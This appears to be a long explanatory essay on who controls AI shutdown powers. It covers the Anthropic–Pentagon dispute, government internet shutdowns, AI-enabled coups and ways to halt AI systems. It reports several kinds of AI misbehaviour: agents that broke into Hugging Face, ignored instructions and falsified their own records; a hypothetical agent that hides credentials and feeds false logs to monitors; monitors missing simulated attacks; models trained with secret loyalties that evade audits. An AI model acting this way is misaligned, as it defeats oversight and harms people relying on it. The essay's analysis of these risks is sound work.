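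The government also cited two incidents. In the first, Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but they were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court accepted that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. The district court found nothing in the record showing what the executive's concern was, and noted that Amodei had told the department he had no objection.

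Michael's strongest evidence came from a meeting on 4 December 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of the two limits. If so, a private executive might have had to approve an urgent military action. This would have applied only to the two prohibited uses. Anthropic had no technical way to block the action, but an officer who respected the contract would still have had to wait for an answer.

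### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. The California district court ruled for the company on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against it two to one on 25 September. The table draws on the district court's order, Steptoe and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

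| Question | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish criticism, in breach of the First Amendment | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did skipping required procedures matter? | Yes | No, the error was harmless |
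| Outcome | Permanent injunction | Exclusion upheld |

The courts could disagree about intent without contradicting each other because the statutes use different words, but they reached opposite conclusions about motive from largely the same facts. Judge Rita Lin, in California, stressed that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic, the supposed saboteur, and that other agencies were working with the company on its Mythos model. The D.C. Circuit had been more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation because it was reluctant to manage the military's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the September ruling, arguing that the second statute also requires malicious intent.

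On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. In the meantime, the department can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but the injunction blocks the wider measures. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's products were "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

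### May a contractor refuse a lawful use?

Thayer (2026) argues against Anthropic in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) was the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the appeal. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems and then keeps a "private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as they can a president who misuses the army. Allowing one supplier to rule out surveillance would also allow another to rule out a war its owner dislikes.

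But the word "veto" overstates Anthropic's power, because the department could buy from someone else. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its supplier. Thayer's argument is stronger during the months it takes to replace a supplier. In March, the military was still using Claude, mainly through a system run by Palantir, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. A sudden withdrawal at that point could have endangered soldiers. Anthropic had offered to keep its models available, on its own terms, for as long as a transition required.

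One argument for letting companies refuse government requests is that a lawful act can still be an abuse. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) supported Anthropic in court, citing the amount of data the department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it. The executive often decides for itself, in secret, what the law permits, and courts may not review a surveillance programme for years, whereas a supplier can object at once. After September 2001, the telephone company Qwest refused to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order. According to press reports, several larger companies cooperated, so Qwest protected its own customers but did not stop the programme.

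Qwest also shows why such refusals are an unreliable check. A refusal stops a government only if the company is hard to replace, and such a company also has the most power to obstruct legitimate policy. If the company is easy to replace, its refusal does little more than draw attention to the issue. OpenAI's agreement with the department may offer less protection than it appears to, because it might rely on guidelines the department can change, as law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested on a Lawfare podcast.

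Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objects to letting a department and a supplier settle these rules by bargaining. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also says Congress should decide. A statute against using AI for mass domestic surveillance would bind every agency and supplier, and would not depend on one company's principles. But it would not help if the governing majority wanted the surveillance.

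Whoever sets the rules, the timing of a company's refusal matters. A company that states its limits before signing lets the government buy elsewhere or plan around them, while one that invents a limit during an operation uses the customer's dependence as leverage. Anthropic's two limits had been in its contracts with the department all along, so they were much closer to the first case. The government has a strong claim to stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, but a much weaker claim to ruin that company's business with others. Anthropic argues in its petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Few companies would refuse any demand if refusing meant exclusion from the whole defence industry.

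### Employees, owners and investors

Someone inside a company may use its off-switch without permission. In November 2017, a worker on his last day at Twitter deactivated Trump's account for 11 minutes. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without authorisation. An insider with similar access to a model used by hospitals could shut it down or quietly alter its advice. An insider who could influence the model's training might even make it secretly advance the interests of a particular person or group.

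A company can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve any important change, but that rule restrains an engineer more than an owner. In the Kherson case, the order came from the top, so no internal rule was likely to stop it. The engineer reportedly told colleagues "We have to do this", and they complied.

Investors and staff can also override the people formally in charge. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

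Anthropic has faced a new version of this problem since it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It had earlier created a trust to choose a majority of its board, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. Public shareholders may still press the company to accept terms that bring in government revenue. Freedom Bunker reports that the shares opened at $111.50, closed their first day at $97.17 and were trading around $87.63 the next morning, when Michael repeated his accusation. They were already falling before he spoke, so these prices are not evidence that he caused the drop.

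### Should companies keep the switch?

The best reason to leave the off-switch with developers is that they know their models. In the negotiations, Amodei based his limits on how Claude behaves and where it fails, which few officials could judge as well. But a hospital's doctors know much more than a developer about what happens after a shutdown, so they need a say in the decision.

Companies can also close an account in minutes, without drafting an order or waiting for a judge. That speed is of little use if the warning does not reach someone willing to act on it, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion. A company also loses revenue or ground to rivals as soon as it cuts off service, while much of the harm from continuing may fall on people outside the company. This gives it a reason to wait for stronger evidence than the public would want.

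Distance from politics is the hardest advantage to assess. A company that can refuse a government's demands makes it harder for a minister to turn off hospitals' AI in districts that voted against him. But the company has to be able to withstand the consequences of refusing, and developers rely on governments for contracts, permits and protection from competitors. Anthropic had wealth, other customers and good lawyers when it refused the Pentagon, and it still lost its place in the department's supply chain. A smaller company might have given in immediately, and the public might never have learned that it had been pressured.

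## Governments that could turn AI and shutdown powers against their own citizens

An elected government is the obvious alternative to a company as holder of the off-switch, because voters can remove it and courts can review what it does. But elections, courts and newspapers need electricity and communications, so a government that lawfully controls those services could cut off the people who are supposed to hold it to account.

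South Korea's government came close to using shutdown powers against its own citizens on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. His interior minister, Lee Sang-min, passed on an order to cut electricity and water to news organisations that Yoon considered hostile. The Korea Herald's *Appeals court sentences ex-interior minister to 9 years over martial law role* names the newspapers Hankyoreh and Kyunghyang Shinmun and the broadcasters MBC and JTBC as targets. Nobody carried out the order, because lawmakers overturned martial law within hours, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

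The trial judge treated the order as part of an insurrection because using force against critical media makes a plot easier to carry out by weakening public opposition, GDN Online reported. In May 2026 an appeals court raised Lee's sentence from seven years to nine. The plan did not involve AI, but it shows that the leader of an established democracy may try to use basic services against critics.

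### Seizure of power, emergency action and erosion

In a seizure of power from within, people who already hold office or military command take control that the law does not give them, usually by disabling the institutions that could stop or remove them. Political scientists call this a self-coup when the head of government leads it.

In its first hour, a lawful emergency can look much like an unlawful one, with soldiers in the streets and the president on television. They differ in whether the emergency has legal grounds, whether the government followed the required procedure, and whether courts and parliament can still end it. South Korea's constitution allows martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, and requires the president to lift it if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. The Constitutional Court removed President Yoon from office in April 2025 after finding that his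 decree lacked legal grounds and broke the required procedures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

Yoon says that declaring martial law is not in itself an insurrection, and that he wanted to warn an opposition he accuses of abusing its power in the legislature. A court could accept the first claim and still convict him for how he used his troops. The trial court found that he had illegally mobilised soldiers and police to take over the legislature, arrest opponents and rule unchecked for a considerable time, according to Mediafax's *Un procuror cere pedeapsa cu moartea pentru fostul președinte sud-coreean*. It sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026. He appealed, and the verdict is due on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

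Democracy can also erode gradually, without a single decisive night. A government might fill the courts with loyalists as judges retire, withdraw state advertising from critical newspapers and redraw electoral districts. Each step may be legal, and citizens may never find a moment that clearly calls for resistance. The research on emergency powers described earlier mostly measures this kind of decline. Shutdown powers can contribute to it if people get so used to losing the internet during protests that they stop objecting.

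### Internet shutdowns

Many governments already switch off communications. *When repression meets resistance* (2026), by Access Now, a digital rights group that campaigns against shutdowns, counts 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Conflict triggered 125 of the 2025 shutdowns. Myanmar had the most, with 95, and the authorities in India, a democracy, imposed 65.

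The total includes both complete blackouts and blocks on single platforms. The Wire lists Albania, Lithuania and the United States among seven countries that joined the count in 2025. Albania, for example, had blocked TikTok. The count also misses many cases. Access Now's database has only 17 domestic shutdowns for Russia, although the group believes the authorities there imposed hundreds or thousands of disruptions. The figures therefore show that shutdowns are routine, but they are a poor measure of how fast the practice is growing.

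Tanzania cut off the internet for five days around its election of 29 October 2025, in which the main opposition party could not take part. Protests broke out and security forces fired on people. Maria Sarungi, a Tanzanian activist quoted by Access Now, says they shot and killed thousands under cover of the blackout. There is no agreed death toll, partly because the shutdown made evidence so hard to gather. Citizens filmed some of the killings but could send the recordings out only in small batches until service returned.

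In January 2026, Uganda's communications regulator suspended public internet access two days before a presidential election, saying it wanted to curb misinformation, electoral fraud and incitement to violence. False rumours can start riots, but the shutdown also helped the government seeking re-election, because it kept voters from checking rumours and made it harder for opposition parties to report fraud at polling places.

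India's government gave a more formal justification when it cut off phones and internet in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019, as it revoked the region's autonomy. It expected protests and violence, and rules under an 1885 telegraph law allowed officials to suspend service in a public emergency or for public safety. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor, challenged the shutdown, and in January 2020 India's Supreme Court held that such orders must be published, proportionate and limited in time. The ruling made later shutdowns easier to challenge, but it came five months into this one. It also left the authorities to review their own orders, and high-speed mobile internet did not return to the whole region until February 2021.

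Courts also struggle to test security claims while a shutdown is under way. Russia's government says it disrupts mobile internet to stop drone attacks. Access Now replies that drones do not strictly need mobile internet and that many disruptions happened in areas without attacks. Some drones do use mobile networks, so the justification may be true in some places and a pretext in others. In Kenya, civil society groups have challenged four shutdowns in the High Court, hoping to set a precedent that other African courts will follow.

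A general shutdown harms the government that orders it, because it also stops payments, businesses and the ruling party's own messages. AI could reduce that harm by helping officials decide whom to cut off. A government that can identify a few thousand organisers from their messages and contacts can disconnect only them rather than anger a whole city.

### Why coups have needed many people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson explains that coups have historically depended on the cooperation of wider society. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise argues that dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings.

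The Korean trials show how many people even a failed attempt requires. Soldiers and police had to blockade the National Assembly, and the interior minister had to ask the fire chief for help with the power and water cuts. The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* (2026) reports that the justice minister called in the official responsible for travel bans and told the head of the prison service to check how many detainees the prisons could hold. The Constitutional Court said lawmakers were able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

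The next premise is that AI could do these people's work. This seems most plausible for technicians, since models can already take over simulated office networks unaided, and for officials who draft orders or compile lists of people to detain. It is least plausible for soldiers, since machines could not have replaced the troops at the National Assembly in 2024. But the paper is about future systems, including armed robots, that outperform people across most of this work.

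The third premise is that if AI takes over this work, the people it replaces lose the chance to refuse. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, any of whom can wreck it by refusing, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AI that always obeys replaces 17 of them, the chance that the remaining three all obey is 0.9^3, or about 73%.

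In practice, people don't decide independently. Soldiers watch each other and tend to obey or refuse together, so large plots may succeed more than 12% of the time. The assumption that the AI always obeys matters more. If one model did the work of all 17 officials, its single judgement would replace 17 separate ones, which together give an 83% chance of at least one refusal. The model would be a better safeguard than the officials if it reliably refused unlawful orders, but it would be no safeguard if it were trained to obey its commander.

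The argument therefore depends on how developers train the AI and who can retrain it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether military AI that controls dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience. Militaries have reasons to leave little room for it, because a weapon that has to evaluate each order before acting is slow and might refuse a lawful one in battle.

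Davidson adds a longer-term concern in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Countries have needed healthy, educated and reasonably free citizens to stay competitive, which has given rulers a reason to look after them. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken. Citizens could then lose influence without a coup, because strikes and tax revolts would no longer hurt the government. This part of the argument is more speculative, since it depends on AI replacing most human labour and on rulers caring about their citizens mainly for their work.

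### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors, one of which is AI that is openly loyal to office-holders. A president might replace civil servants with AI agents that answer only to the president's office, and justify this as a way to save money and carry out the voters' wishes. If those agents also controlled the electricity grid, the president could black out a province without any engineer's consent.

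AI with hidden loyalties is another risk. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed tendency, deliberately instilled in a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. The model may act on it only in response to a narrow trigger, such as a code word, or may constantly assess when to act. Its actions can range from a single pre-planned one to any it selects as helpful to that actor. A grid controller that opened certain breakers on receiving a code word would be at the simple end of both scales. One that covertly favoured the ruling party in all its work would be at the other end, and its favouritism would be harder to distinguish from ordinary errors.

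*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that these escape black-box audits, which examine only a model's answers. It also cites a deployed frontier model that consistently consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is probably xAI's Grok 4, which users found in July 2025 was searching for Elon Musk's posts. xAI said the model had tried on its own to match the company's views. If so, the behaviour was not deliberate and does not meet the definition of a secret loyalty, though it could affect users in the same way.

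The third risk factor is exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design. A small group could use it to gain power before others understood what it could do. Limited releases already create a mild version of this. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave some defenders a short head start, but it also let the company decide which organisations got one. A government that secretly controlled the best model and could delay its competitors might keep its lead longer.

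These risks can combine. A defence minister with exclusive access to a model could order engineers to give it a hidden loyalty and then install it across the government as an efficiency measure.

### Safeguards and who would enforce them

The paper proposes that AI developers make and enforce rules against using their systems to seize power, audit models for secret loyalties, and share frontier capabilities with several independent groups. It recommends that governments adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the projects that develop it, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

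Buying from several suppliers is probably the easiest of these to justify, because it also protects against faults and companies that threaten to cut off service. It would help little if the same official could give orders to every supplier. Sharing capabilities prevents one group from monopolising them but gives more people access to dangerous hacking tools. A government could limit that danger by sharing only with a parliamentary committee, the courts' technical staff and a few outside evaluators, though a ruling party might choose evaluators friendly to it.

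Auditors need access to more than a model's answers. Kwon and colleagues want researchers to build models with known secret loyalties and measure how well existing defences detect them. They think governance and public scrutiny may be enough for open loyalties, such as instructions in a published document, but that hidden ones need technical solutions. Their proposals are for research, so no government can yet buy a test that reliably shows a model has no secret loyalties.

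The executive often decides for itself what is lawful, which weakens rules that make AI refuse unlawful orders. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic exposed this weakness. A model that deferred to the government's lawyers would have had little reason to refuse Yoon's orders until a court had ruled, whereas a person can recognise that an armed blockade of parliament is wrong without a ruling. A model could learn to recognise such clear cases too, but its developer would then be writing part of a country's constitutional law.

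Training a model to refuse orders does not protect against an order to switch the model off. A model that chose which shutdown orders to accept would be like the robot in the off-switch game that trusts its own judgement more than the human's. If a president ordered the shutdown of a model that the courts used, only people who refused to carry out the order, or controls that require more than one person's approval, could stop it.

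### Uses of the switch against opponents

Governments have already cut off services to regions and protesters, as the table shows. The versions that depend on AI are still hypothetical.

| Use of the power | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting a region's phones and internet | Jammu and Kashmir, 2019 | Documented; India cited public safety |
| Denying a region basic services | Tigray, Ethiopia, 2020–2022 | Documented; the government blamed its opponents for damage |
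| Blacking out the internet around an election | Tanzania, 2025 | Documented |
| Cutting power and water to news services | South Korea, 2024 | Order documented, never carried out |
| Creating a crisis as a pretext for emergency rule | Drone flights into North Korea, 2024 | Found by a court; Yoon disputes the motive |
| Using an infrastructure failure as a pretext | A leader blames an accidental blackout on the opposition | Hypothetical |
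| Withdrawing AI from opponents' districts | A minister suspends a hospital model only where he lost | Hypothetical |
| Disabling a rival's or a court's systems | A stop order covers the model a court uses to manage its cases | Hypothetical |

Tigray was the most severe of these cases. During the war there, people went without electricity, phones and banks for long periods. UN-appointed experts found reasonable grounds to believe that Ethiopia's federal government and its allies had deliberately deprived them of services they needed to survive. A government willing to do that would hardly hesitate to withdraw an AI service, but Ethiopia's government did not need AI to cut off essential services.

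A South Korean appeals court found on 4 December 2026 that drone flights into North Korea were meant to provoke the North and so create grounds for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The court cut former president Yoon's sentence in that case from 30 years to 23. His lawyers say the flights were a response to the thousands of balloons carrying rubbish that North Korea had sent south. An infrastructure failure could provide a similar pretext with less risk of war. A leader could declare an emergency long before investigators traced the failure to, say, a faulty generator.

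Korean lawmakers depended on communications on the night of the declaration. They voted about two and a half hours after Yoon's announcement, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, livestreamed his journey to the National Assembly and urged citizens to gather there. The motion needed 151 of the assembly's 300 votes and received 190. If the government had shut down Seoul's mobile networks when Yoon made the announcement, some lawmakers would have arrived late or not at all, and fewer citizens would have come to stand in front of the soldiers. Nobody knows whether the motion would have lost 40 votes, enough to defeat it, but a shutdown of a few hours that night could have mattered more than a week-long shutdown at another time.

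A stop order for an AI system would be a quieter method. An official could find a real flaw in a model that the courts use and suspend the model on safety grounds just before a case about the election. The flaw might even justify a suspension when no such case was pending. Judges could still work on paper, but if clerks relied on the model to find and sort filings, an urgent hearing might be delayed by several days. Such an order would look like routine administration, unlike soldiers at the courthouse door. Opponents would have to show that the government had left similar flaws alone elsewhere, which would require access to records that the government holds.

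### Objections

Physical systems still need people, which limits what an abusive government can do with AI alone. Repair crews in Ukraine closed breakers by hand after hackers had opened them, and Korean utility workers could have reconnected a television station. But cutting a service from a control room takes fewer people than restoring it across a city, and someone trying to seize power may only need the outage to last until morning. It is also unclear how far down the chain of command an order would get before anyone refused. According to the Korea Herald, the appeals court in Lee Sang-min's case could not establish that fire stations had been put on standby, and acquitted him of abuse of authority. However, CNA's *Seoul court extends ex-minister's term in martial law case* lists abuse of power among the charges for which he was sentenced. According to both reports, he asked the fire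 chief to cooperate, and the request may have come to nothing simply because time ran out.

Anyone who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ignored their instructions. If a plotter's agents did the same, they might expose the plot, or the plotter might lose control of it. That risk may well deter a cautious general, but a desperate president facing removal could accept it, especially if advisers underestimated it. If the AI escaped human control, the rest of the country would bear the consequences.

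Federal states and independent courts make it harder for one person to seize everything. In the United States, states run elections and some 3,000 utilities supply electricity, so a president cannot black out hostile districts through one company. AI may be more concentrated, since a handful of developers supply most frontier models. Federalism also creates more potential abusers. State governments issue many of India's shutdown orders, and a governor could abuse a local switch while the national government behaved properly. South Korea stopped Yoon without a federal system because enough lawmakers reached the chamber. Two years later, its courts are still deciding who was responsible. The Korea Times' *Top court overturns 15-year prison term for ex-PM Han* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court overturned the former prime minister's sentence in November 2026.

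*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that AI could also strengthen institutions in fragile states by improving record keeping and reducing corruption, as long as it helps people oversee the government without taking over their work. The paper calls this especially speculative, but a reliable record of who ordered a blackout and when would have helped people in Tanzania if the government could not delete it.

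The most serious objection to denying governments an off-switch is that a state without emergency powers is also unsafe. If agents were damaging a power company and their developer would not or could not stop them, a government that had to wait for new legislation would fail to protect people. The danger of a biased stop order doesn't mean that nobody should be able to stop a dangerous model, just as Yoon's abuse of martial law doesn't mean that South Korea should have no law for wartime. But a government can have the power to halt a particular AI system because of evidence about its behaviour without also having the power to disconnect a province. A law that granted only the first power would leave a dishonest minister with fewer services he could cut off to harm opponents, although he could still misuse it wherever hospitals or courts had come to depend on the model.

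## The technical means of stopping an AI system

A law can let a minister halt one dangerous model without letting her disconnect a province, but somebody has to carry out the order. Axios notes that the strongest AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. An engineer can cancel an agent's passwords, halt the model behind it or close the building where it runs. Each step requires different people to act and turns off different things.

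*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the options in six levels, from the most precise to the bluntest. The paper, from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, covers the United States and focuses on a mid-sized emergency, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on machines that investigators can identify. The actors and reasons for failure in the table come from the paper. The side effects are typical ones and depend on what else shares the same account, model or building.

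| Rung | Who can act | What else goes down | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | The developer, or the company using the agent | Nothing | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Revoking credentials and disconnecting the agent | Developer, cloud provider | Other programs that use the same accounts | The agent has passwords or accounts nobody knows about |
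| 3. Halting the model | Developer | Every service built on that model | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Closing the facility | Data centre operator | Other tenants' computers | The operator refuses, cannot respond or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Cutting the facility's network | Internet carriers and exchanges, the building's operator | Everyone who relies on those connections | A single missed connection keeps the agent online |
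| 6. Cutting its electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Other tenants, and perhaps neighbours on the same line | Backup power, or computers abroad |

### Spotting the agent and cancelling its passwords

Monitoring doesn't stop an AI system by itself, but operators need it to know when to use the other methods. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that reads the reasoning its agents write out and alerts staff to anything dangerous. According to Axios, staff must then pause the agent's activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

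Such monitors still miss many attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitor missed 20 of them every time and reliably caught only eight. METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found further weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Agents that drift into violations without hiding them may be easier to catch. Perez cites a study in which a monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average almost four steps before they happened.

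Once staff know which agent is at fault, they can revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other services. MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, sells a product for this called Agent Kill Switch, which can block a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but a company can only cancel credentials it knows about. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. The survey was by Kiteworks, which sells security software and so benefits from alarm about the results.

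An agent can also be too easy to stop. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If a hospital's agent obeyed anyone who claimed to be in charge, a saboteur could switch it off without hacking skills. A stop command therefore needs a check on who is giving it, and the check must be quick enough for an emergency.

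### Halting the model or closing the building

A developer that hosts its own model can halt it for everyone within minutes. This is useful when nobody knows which of thousands of agents is causing the damage, but it also stops all the harmless ones. It does not stop copies running on other companies' machines.

The operator of a data centre can switch off the machines an AI agent runs on. Many companies rent space in shared buildings, known as colocation centres, so shutting down a whole building to stop one agent might take a bank's computers down too. An operator that knows which racks the agent uses can switch off only those. It may still refuse, perhaps for fear that its customer will sue, and getting a court order takes time.

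Whoever halts a system must also make sure it stays safe afterwards. Perez describes a train loaded with crude oil that stood on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. Its brakes relied partly on air pressure from a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Similarly, if engineers halt an AI agent halfway through moving patient records, doctors could have only half a record, so the engineers need to know what the agent was doing and who will finish the job.

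### Cutting the network and the electricity

An agent without a network connection can keep running, but it can no longer reach a hospital or a power company. The machines and their records also stay intact for investigators. However, a large data centre has links through several carriers, and all of them have to cooperate to disconnect it.

Engineers design data centres to survive a power cut. Batteries take over at once, and generators follow. *Flexing their intelligence* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that a transmission line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, in July 2026 made data centres there switch to backup power, and more than 3 gigawatts of demand left the grid almost instantly. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If a utility disconnected a building running a rogue agent, the generators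 would probably start, and officials would then have to get inside or wait for the fuel to run out.

The government sometimes relies on this independence. During a heatwave that month, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their generators so that residents could run air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Officials may not know how much power a site can produce. New Jersey fined a data centre that powers Microsoft's Copilot $1 million after a drone exposed 62 secretly installed gas generators (Hale, 2026, *New Jersey hits data center powering Microsoft Copilot with $1m fine*).

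A sudden disconnection can also disturb the grid. Three gigawatts is roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors, and when that much demand disappears, power stations briefly produce more electricity than customers are using. American officials lack a quick legal way to order a disconnection. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reports that an agent might copy itself elsewhere while they waited for a court.

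### Chips that need permission to run

Some researchers would build the off-switch into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence. If the licences expired regularly, an authority could stop a chip anywhere by not renewing its licence, even if the data centre had its own power and its operator refused to help.

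No chip-level control is ready to enforce a stop. In September 2026, Axios reported that versions of the technology exist but that CNAS thinks they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, were more pessimistic a year earlier. Their paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rated the readiness of chip-level controls as low, which in its scheme means that even working prototypes are lacking. The two assessments may partly reflect different standards, since a licence check that works for a cooperative customer is much easier to build than one that withstands an owner with a laboratory and months to defeat it.

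Barnett and colleagues gave high grades to data-centre controls and regular inspections, so governments could probably introduce these sooner than licensed chips. Licensed chips would also need agreement among the countries that have access to advanced chips, and chips already in use would keep working without a licence. If the scheme worked, whoever issued the licences could switch off a court's AI as easily as a rogue AI agent. Anyone who stole the issuer's digital keys might be able to do the same, and a long failure of the licensing computers could shut down AI systems by accident.

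### A modified model on rented machines

Colgan and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how several means of stopping an AI system can fail together. A developer licenses a frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it in a colocation centre. The contract limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the modified agent or the machines, so the developer cannot halt the model.

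Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list to revoke. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the monitoring looks normal. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders.

The data centre's operator could still switch off the firm's machines, but it sees the firm as an ordinary paying customer. A hospital that traced the intrusion to the building would have to persuade the operator, or a court, that the firm's records were wrong. Cutting the network would mean contacting every carrier that serves the building. Cutting the electricity would start the generators, and if those failed, the outage would also shut down innocent tenants.

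Colgan and colleagues argue that the failures in this case are linked rather than coincidental, because a capable agent could cause several of them by deceiving staff and falsifying records. The agents at Hugging Face did falsify records of their own actions, though the false entries that METR found were small and obvious. It is less clear that an agent could keep up such a deception for weeks while hundreds of victims complained. The firm's managers could end the incident in an afternoon if they believed the victims, so the damage would depend mostly on how long they trusted their own logs instead.

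It would also help if the contract required a remote off-switch for modified copies or gave the developer a right to inspect them. But a remote off-switch would give the developer the kind of power over customers that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having.

### Copies out of reach

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues infer that the sites able to run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those able to train it. They also concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and give the order.

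Open-weight models are even harder to stop because people already have copies by the time anyone decides to stop them. A website can remove the download, which slows new users but doesn't affect existing copies. Barnett and colleagues list two possible remedies, models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes, and rate both as low in readiness. Defenders would have to rely instead on blocking accounts, closing particular data centres and protecting the targets.

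An American court can order a company in Virginia to switch off machines running an AI agent, but it needs a foreign government's help to reach an operator abroad who has no business in the United States. An ally would probably help but would want to see the evidence first. A hostile government might willingly let the agent keep running.

Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is already on phones, laptops and networks, and that "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." That is too pessimistic for the largest models, which need specialised computers, but closer to the truth for small ones, which can still run an agent that does damage.

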